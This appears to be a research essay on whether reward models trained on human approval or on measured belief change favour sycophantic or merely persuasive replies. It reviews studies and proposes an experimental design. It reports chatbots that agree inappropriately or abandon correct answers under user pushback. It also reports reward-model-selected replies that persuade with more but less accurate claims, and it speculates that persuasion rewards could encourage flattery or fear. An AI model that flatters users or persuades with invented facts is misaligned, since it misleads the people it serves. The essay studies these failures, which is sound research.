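"Sycophancy" is too broad a term for what a reward model might learn from Community Alignment. The dataset's annotators hardly favoured replies that agreed with the user, but they did favour optimistic replies that left out criticism. A reward model trained on their choices might learn to be encouraging without learning to endorse false claims. Reddit voters, by contrast, preferred a critical stance. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for comparing such datasets, finds that arena votes do not appear to favour polite replies, although other human labels do.

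Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so their results cannot show where truthfulness ranks. Some of the features can also be misleading. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. But most annotators placed themselves at the centre or on the left, and the researchers think the topic was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability on every prompt.

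One of their experiments tested whether particular labels cause a reward model to favour unsafe replies. They trained a small reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and measured how often it gave safe replies the highest score. It did so 8.9% of the time, while random scoring would have achieved 25%. Then they took up to 1,000 comparisons in which a voter had most clearly preferred an unsafe reply to a refusal, switched the winner and the loser, and trained again. The safety score rose to 46.2%, with no detectable loss on other tests. A small group of labels had caused a large part of the reward model's behaviour. Voters who dislike refusals are enough to produce this effect, even if none of them wants an unsafe chatbot. The experiment concerned refusals, so it doesn't show that removing a similar number of labels would eliminate sycophancy.

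When AI judges replace human raters, what a model learns can come from the wording of the judges' instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and had a language model write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one small chatbot with criteria that emphasised it and another with criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average and the second in 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values. The difference was modest, however, and among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

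Finished chatbots provide less direct evidence of what reward models learn. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different points in their training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. When the user objected to an answer, models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped it. Every version with later training did so at least sometimes, and when the user proposed an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as readily as loosely held ones. Later training includes imitating example conversations as well as learning from preferences, so the difference is not necessarily due to preference labels.

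### A reward model that predicts belief change

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a reward model from belief change rather than preferences for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments included 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of an assigned position. Conversations averaged about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers call the outcome belief change, but it is mostly a change in attitude, measured in points on a 0–100 scale.

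They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from the conversation up to any point, how far the participant would end up moving. In later experiments, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest prediction. If *h* is the conversation so far and $m(h, y)$ the predicted movement after reply *y*, the chosen reply was

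$$y^* = \underset{y \,\in\, \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; m(h, y).$$

The reward model thus filtered what the chatbot wrote but did not change the chatbot itself, unlike the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

How much a participant's belief changes depends on the participant as well as on the chatbot. Someone who writes "I've never really thought about this" may be easy to persuade, and the reward model can learn that. But all the candidate replies at a given turn follow the same conversation, so what the participant has already revealed raises or lowers all their predicted scores together and has little influence on which reply scores highest.

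A reward model trained on belief change could still favour phrases that don't persuade anyone. Suppose that in the training conversations GPT-4o tended to write "It sounds as if we agree" to people who were already coming round. The phrase would predict belief change without causing it, and the reward model would score it highly. This is the counterpart of a preference-trained model learning that sustainability loses votes. To avoid mistaking such predictions for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants to chatbots with or without the reward model, so the differences they report are effects of using it.

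### When it made chatbots more persuasive

The reward model added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open-source Llama models, one small and one large. It raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

The gain was smaller for models that companies had already trained for release. It was −0.08 points (not statistically significant) in the second experiment and 0.80 points in the third. The precision-weighted average of the two was 0.63 points.

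Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' models may produce more uniform replies, which leave the reward model less to choose from. A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Treat the whole conversation as a single choice among N candidates, let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' real effects, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between those effects and the reward model's predictions. If both follow a bell curve, the average gain is

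$$\text{gain} = \rho \, s \, m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is how many standard deviations the best of N random draws lies above the average. It is about 1.63 for 12 candidates. With *s* = 4 points and $\rho$ = 0.35 (invented values), the gain is 2.3 points. If the candidates varied only a quarter as much, it would be 0.6.

The researchers used 12 candidates in the second experiment and 20 in the third. Since $m_{20}$ is about 1.87, the larger number should raise the gain by only about 15%, which is too little to explain the difference between a gain of zero and one of 0.80. The third experiment also used a partly different set of models, and chance may have contributed. These gains are not an upper limit on what the method can do, because the researchers assigned one persuasion strategy to each conversation and all the candidates at each turn followed it. A reward model free to choose between strategies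 might achieve more.

They also tried a method without a reward model, training the Llama models to imitate around 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This had no significant effect on persuasion (0.26 points). One likely reason is that some of those conversations were persuasive because the participant was easy to persuade, so imitating the chatbot's side of them didn't help.

### More claims, and fewer accurate ones

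Supplying facts and evidence was the most reliable way to persuade. The researchers assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. Participants moved 10.6 points when the chatbot was told to supply facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two other strategies did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties the position to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

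The reward model also increased the number of claims per conversation, by 1.15 for the Llama models and by 0.32 for the companies' models in the third experiment, though the increase for the companies' models just missed statistical significance. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 more claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that the Llama models gained. If that rate applies to replies chosen by the reward model, most of the gain came from something other than the number of claims. The reward model may have favoured claims that were more relevant or surprising, or replies that better answered the participant's last point, but the published counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

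The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of the Llama models' claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Imitating persuasive conversations raised that share by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive. The strategy of supplying facts reduced accuracy more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used it, the model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. An AI with web search checked the claims, and its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough for comparisons across thousands of conversations, but small differences could still reflect rating errors.

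The inaccurate claims themselves do not appear to have increased persuasion. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive. A plausible explanation is that a chatbot pushed to produce more evidence runs out of accurate information and makes some up. If so, the reward model would neither reward nor penalize inaccuracy, since nothing in its training data marked a claim as false.

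One month after the first experiment, the researchers asked some participants for their views again. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. These participants had talked to ordinary GPT-4o before the reward model was in use, so the result doesn't show whether the extra persuasion from the reward model lasts. The reward model was trained on answers given right after the conversation, so it would give a higher prediction to a reply that produces a large but brief shift than to one that produces a smaller, lasting shift.

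### Two versions of GPT-4o

The largest effect of training in these experiments came from OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, not from the researchers' own training. The August 2024 version moved participants 8.62 points, and the March 2025 version moved them 11.76. When the third experiment compared the two directly, the difference was 3.50 points. The two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. The researchers estimate that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the largest model of the time would gain less, 3.19 points.

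The newer version of GPT-4o was also less accurate, by 12.5 percentage points. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, and several explanations fit equally well. OpenAI may have rewarded something similar to what the study's own reward model rewarded, since that model also increased persuasion and reduced accuracy. Rewarding users' approval may also have made GPT-4o more persuasive as a side effect. Or the newer version may have followed instructions better, which would have made it more persuasive because every chatbot in the experiment had instructions to persuade. Training on longer or more detailed example answers could have had the same effect.

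Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of the sycophantic behaviour that led it to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025, but the persuasion experiments used a version from March, and sycophancy is not the same as persuasiveness. The comparison establishes that a developer's post-training can change persuasiveness substantially, but not that preference labels contributed to the change.

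### How the two rewards would go wrong

Approval and belief change reward different replies when the reader holds a mistaken view. Suppose Fay, who owns a café, tells a chatbot that smoking bans ruin restaurants, and that she is wrong. The developer has assigned the chatbot the position that they don't. The chatbot could send any of four replies, with these invented results:

| Reply | Fay's rating out of 10 | Points moved towards the assigned position |
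|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her warmly | 8 | −5 |
| Corrects her in one sentence | 3 | 5 |
| Corrects her with three accurate figures and admits some uncertainty | 6 | 15 |
| Corrects her with ten confident figures, two of them false | 7 | 25 |

A reward for approval selects the reply that agrees with the user, and a reward for belief change selects the one with ten figures. Neither selects the careful correction. A reward for belief change does not depend on whether the position the developer assigns is true. If the developer had assigned the opposite position, the warm agreement would have ranked first on both measures, even though what it told the user was false.

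In user studies, people have often rated agreeable chatbots higher, and the labels in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena tend to favour responses that agree with the user. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy moved participants by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. A reward for belief change is therefore highest when the reader initially disagrees, whereas a response can earn approval by avoiding disagreement. If a reader is already right and certain of it, a simple "yes" may earn high approval but almost no reward for belief change.

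A reward for belief change could lead a chatbot to use any method that works, including flattery, fear or false intimacy, because the reward measures only how far beliefs move. This is an inference, however, and so far the method that has worked best is supplying information. Giving the chatbot or the reward model details about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, raised persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. But Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model could choose only among replies that a chatbot had already written under a given strategy. Reinforcement learning, which alters the chatbot itself, would search much more widely and might find methods that these experiments didn't include.

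Both rewards probably favour dense, confident factual claims. For belief change, the evidence is that making more claims is linked to greater persuasion. For approval, people in several of Movva and colleagues' datasets preferred direct answers with specific details, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers marked down uncertainty. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment rated assertive responses higher and noticed fewer of the errors in them. If readers rarely detect errors in confident text, both rewards will favour detail whether it is right or wrong.

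The overlap has limits. PRISM annotators liked substantive information but marked down replies that asserted definitive opinions, so they may prefer confident facts to confident verdicts. A list of 25 claims might tire a rater who has to compare it with a shorter reply, even if it would persuade her. Neither Movva and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues scored the same replies with both kinds of reward model. It is a reasonable guess that the two would give similar scores to a dense, confident reply, but the guess is based on separate experiments with different people, tasks and chatbots.

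## How one study could measure both

To compare adoption with approval on the same responses, a researcher first has to show that her questions measure two different things. Psychologists have had a standard test for this since the 1950s.

### The matrix of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959) observed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test score depends partly on the trait the test is meant to measure and partly on the method. Two questionnaires may correlate because they measure the same trait or merely because both are questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

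For adoption and approval, the methods could be self-report and behaviour. Suppose an experimenter has 100 responses, each making a claim that she can check, and many people read each one. For every response she records four averages:

- how much it raised readers' stated credence in its claim, compared with a control group (adoption, self-report)
- how much it raised the price they would pay for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, again compared with a control group (adoption, behaviour)
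- how they rated it out of 10 (approval, self-report)
- how many of them picked the chatbot that wrote it, over another, to answer their next question (approval, behaviour)

She then correlates these averages across the responses. Correlating across readers would run into O'Keefe's objection. The figures here are invented:

| | Adoption, stated | Approval, rating | Adoption, price | Approval, choice |
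|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, stated | (0.85) | | | |
| Approval, rating | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| Adoption, price | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
| Approval, choice | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well a measure agrees with itself when she repeats it. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions for the rest:

1. Two measures of the same trait should clearly correlate. Here they do, at 0.60 for adoption and 0.65 for approval.
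2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method (0.20 and 0.25).
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method (0.45 and 0.30).
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

The matrix meets the first three conditions, so adoption and approval are related but distinct in this example. Testing the fourth requires at least three traits, because two traits have only one relation. Perceived persuasiveness would be a natural third, and adding it would show whether it correlates more strongly with approval than with adoption, as the experiment by Eder and colleagues suggests.

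A researcher who used only the stated credence and the rating would have found a correlation of 0.45 and might have concluded that people largely approve of what convinces them. The correlation across methods is only about half that. If the price had also correlated with the rating at 0.60, all the questions would probably have measured much the same thing.

Real matrices often fail to meet these conditions. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which pupils' ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The third condition is the hardest to meet, and they thought most research on differences between people probably did not meet it. Behaviour also depends on more than belief, since a cautious person offers a low price for the ticket whatever she believes. Researchers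 have since built statistical models to separate traits from methods, but according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to reach a solution, and there is no consensus on which to use.

### The halo effect

One reason for high correlations within a method is the halo effect, in which one good impression of a person or thing raises every rating of it. Campbell and Fiske trace the idea to Edward Thorndike, who found in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he thought was unreasonably high.

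A rater who likes the tone of a response may also mark it as accurate, clear and complete without checking any of these. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have done the reverse, marking factual errors in responses that had only answered the wrong prompt. But a high correlation between two ratings doesn't prove a halo effect, because the two qualities may really go together. Campbell and Fiske argue that separating these explanations requires measuring several traits with several methods.

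### Systems that asked separate questions

Between 2022 and 2024, several developers asked people more than one question about the same AI text. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA did this for the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference. About 1,000 American raters scored 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on the same five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. The reward model predicts each of the five scores separately, which should make it less likely to mistake length for quality.

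In the second HelpSteer dataset, helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity. In the first, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.85. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more now that nearly all responses are coherent. But the first dataset had one rater for each response and the second had at least three. Combining several raters' scores cancels some of their random errors, which by itself can raise a correlation.

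The two scores also overlap by definition. The guideline combined correctness with completeness, so a response lost correctness points if it left something out. A completely irrelevant response scored 0, even if every sentence in it was true.

A rough calculation suggests that raters' errors on the two scores were linked as well. Agreement between raters was about 0.79 for each quality. If each published score is the average of three raters whose errors are independent, its reliability is

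$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92.$$

The usual correction for imprecise measurement divides the correlation of 0.943 by 0.92, which gives about 1.03, an impossible value for a correlation. The likely reason is that raters who scored a response too high on correctness also tended to score it too high on helpfulness. This is only weak evidence of linked errors, because the excess is small and the agreement statistic isn't exactly a correlation. A halo effect would link the errors, but they would also be linked if a rater missed a false claim and then scored the response as both correct and helpful. In that case, her belief would have influenced her approval.

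Raters scored correctness only after reading the response, so the score records their level of belief at that point, not a change in it. They also marked whether they were very, somewhat or not confident in the score, and this confidence rating is closer to a credence.

DeepMind's question-answering system GopherCite backed each answer with a quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), raters saw two answers and marked whether each was plausible, whether its quotation supported it, and which answer they preferred. "Plausible" meant only that the answer would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. "Supported" meant that the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true, and it excluded answers the rater knew to be false, so this question was partly about belief.

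The developers trained the language model to imitate answers judged both plausible and supported. They trained the reward model on 33,242 comparisons to jointly predict which answer raters preferred and whether each answer was both plausible and supported.

On short factual questions, raters judged 80% of the best system's answers plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% of human-written answers. They preferred the system's answers to the human ones 49.5% of the time, and a preference of 50% would mean that the system was as good as people. Both results show the system performing almost as well as people.

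On questions that called for an explanation, a version of the model that had learned only from a few examples in its prompt gave plausible and supported answers 20.7% of the time, and raters preferred its answers to popular Reddit answers 30.4% of the time. With fine-tuning and a reward model to pick the best of 64 attempts, these figures rose to 57.9% and 41.7%. The share of supported answers nearly tripled, but the system still lost most comparisons. Menick and colleagues report that preferences often depended on an answer's structure rather than its content. The system did not become more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of deliberately tricky questions, because a quotation can support a false answer, for example when it comes from a page about a fictional world.

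DeepMind also built the Habermas Machine, which helps small groups find common ground. Members write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age, and the system drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) present the first version in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Participants rated how much they agreed with each statement and, separately, how good it was. The researchers trained the language model on statements rated high in quality, but didn't select them by agreement because they wanted to keep a variety of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which predicted from a person's written opinion which of two statements that person would agree with more. In the later version, described in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*,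 such predictions serve as votes in a simulated election between the drafts.

The agreement ratings again measure how much people agree, not how much their agreement changed. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) add that people may endorse a statement that doesn't fully match their view because they consider it the outcome of a fair process. Endorsing a statement for that reason is closer to accepting it than to believing it.

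But Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their positions before and after the discussions. They measured agreement in a group by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side of an issue from the percentage on the larger side, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. In three sets of groups, this score rose by 6 to 9 points after people used the system. It didn't change in groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. So the statements appear to have changed people's positions, although the developers had trained the system only to win endorsement.

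These experiments include much of what a study of adoption and approval needs: ratings of agreement and quality, rankings of the same statements, positions before and after discussion, and a comparison group. However, participants stated their positions only before the first of three discussions and after the last, and they saw several statements on each question, so a change of position cannot be traced to a particular statement. People who endorsed the final statement more strongly were also more influenced by the rest of their group, but endorsement was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the influence.

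### A design for belief and labels together

A study that measured both outcomes for each response could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose 20 factual claims that many people are unsure about. For each claim, language models write ten responses, five that assert it and five that deny it.
2. A week before the experiment, participants state their credence in the claims, mixed in with unrelated ones so that the purpose is less obvious.
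3. For each claim, the researchers assign participants at random to one of three roles. Readers see one response. Raters see two and choose the better one under an ordinary labelling guideline. Controls read about something unrelated.
4. Everyone states their credence again. Half of the raters do this before they choose a response, and half do it afterwards.
5. Some weeks later, participants state their credence once more, and raters see a few of the same pairs again.

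For each claim, readers and raters have to be different people because a rater's final credence depends on both responses. The readers' credences show how far each response moves people by itself. One person can be a reader for one claim, a rater for another and a control for a third.

Raters should compare responses as well as score them. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a follow-up to the NVIDIA dataset, notes that two responses can both score 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research on decisions in which people sometimes chose one option but gave the other a higher number. They also recommend showing options in random order, which helps identify raters who choose with little thought.

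Asking half the raters for their belief first and the other half for their choice first shows how far one answer influences the other. Stating a belief first could sway the choice, and a rater who chooses first has a reason to report a belief that fits her choice. If the link between belief and choice is much stronger in one half, the order of the questions accounts for part of the link in that half.

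The study would have to be large. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, changes in confidence had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Suppose the true effects of responses on the same side of a claim differ from one another by much less, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If *n* people read each response, the reliability of the measured effects is

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 20^2/n}.$$

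This is 0.5 with 100 readers per response and 0.8 with 400. Getting 400 readers for each of 200 responses would take 80,000 readings, which 8,000 people could provide by reading ten responses each. That is demanding but possible, since Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 people for their experiments on political persuasion.

### Changing the belief but not the response

Suppose the study finds that raters usually choose the response whose claim they believe. Belief may have caused the choice. But a rater may also believe a claim because she likes the response (a halo effect), or clear writing may have made the response both more convincing and more pleasant to read. All three explanations predict the same correlation. Measuring credence beforehand doesn't show which is correct, because clear writing could have changed both her belief and her choice.

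The researchers need to change what raters believe without changing the responses they read. Before the comparison, they could show a randomly chosen group of raters a short, accurate fact-check of the claim, and show the other raters a fact-check of an unrelated claim. If only the first group saw a fact-check, those raters might pay more attention to accuracy simply because the fact-check had reminded them of it.

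Suppose response A falsely claims that smoking bans halve restaurants' income and response B denies it. These results are invented:

| | Average credence in the claim after reading | Raters who choose A |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact-check | 0.60 | 60% |
| Relevant fact-check | 0.30 | 45% |

The responses are the same in both rows, so their style cannot explain the difference. The effect of belief on the choice is

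$$\frac{P(\text{A, relevant check}) - P(\text{A, unrelated check})}{\text{credence, relevant check} - \text{credence, unrelated check}} = \frac{0.45 - 0.60}{0.30 - 0.60} = 0.5.$$

A 10-point fall in credence thus lowers A's share of choices by about 5 points. If the fact-check had lowered credence but left the choices unchanged, belief would have had little influence on the label, however strongly the two were correlated.

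The result would also replace the arbitrary factor of 4 in the earlier worked model, where the score difference was $4\,[c - (1 - c)] + s$. If every rater in a group had that group's average credence, these percentages would imply a factor of about 1 and a style advantage of about 0.2 for A.

Together with the readers' results, this gives an estimate of how much persuasion helps a response get chosen. If one response leaves readers' credence 10 points higher than another response arguing the same side, its share of choices should rise by about 5 points through belief alone. This assumes that a belief affects the choice in the same way whether it comes from an argument or a fact-check. That may be false if, for example, raters resent a response that tries hard to win them over.

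### Testing the reward model

Finally, the researchers would score all 200 responses with a reward model trained on the labels and compare the scores with the measured effects on belief. The comparison has to hold fixed how much each response agrees with the user. A reward model has no information about a reader's view unless the prompt includes it, so the researchers would write prompts in which the user states a view.

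Suppose a user writes that she doubts that smoking bans reduce heart attacks, and four responses have these invented results:

| Response | Reward score | Points moved towards the response's side |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her, briefly | 2.0 | 2 |
| Agrees with her, in detail | 2.4 | 4 |
| Disagrees with her, briefly | 1.0 | 6 |
| Disagrees with her, in detail | 1.4 | 8 |

Across all four responses, the correlation between score and persuasion is −0.66, which suggests that the reward model penalises persuasion. But it only favours agreement. Between two responses on the same side, the more persuasive one scores 0.4 higher. The researchers should therefore compare only responses that take the same side in answer to the same prompt, and estimate *b* in

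$$r_i - r_j = b\,(m_i - m_j) + \text{error},$$

where *r* is the reward score of a response and *m* its measured effect on belief. Here *b* is 0.2 per point. The number of readers matters at this stage too, because random error in *m* pulls the estimate towards zero. With 100 readers per response and a reliability of 0.5, it would be only about half its true size.

Responses on the same side can still differ in how much they flatter the user. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations with a chatbot and rate it. The ratings fell into three groups, which they call uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. These were related but distinct, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.62. People tended to view excitement favourably and obsequiousness unfavourably. Researchers could use the scale to check whether a difference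 in reward scores merely reflects a difference in enthusiasm.

A positive *b* would mean that selecting responses by reward score also selects for persuasion, but it wouldn't show why. Raters may have rewarded clarity, which also makes responses persuasive. To test whether raters' beliefs affected the labels, the researchers could train two reward models, one on labels from raters who saw relevant fact-checks and one on labels from raters who saw unrelated ones. If persuasive false responses score lower with the first model than with the second, raters' beliefs about those claims had been raising the responses' scores.
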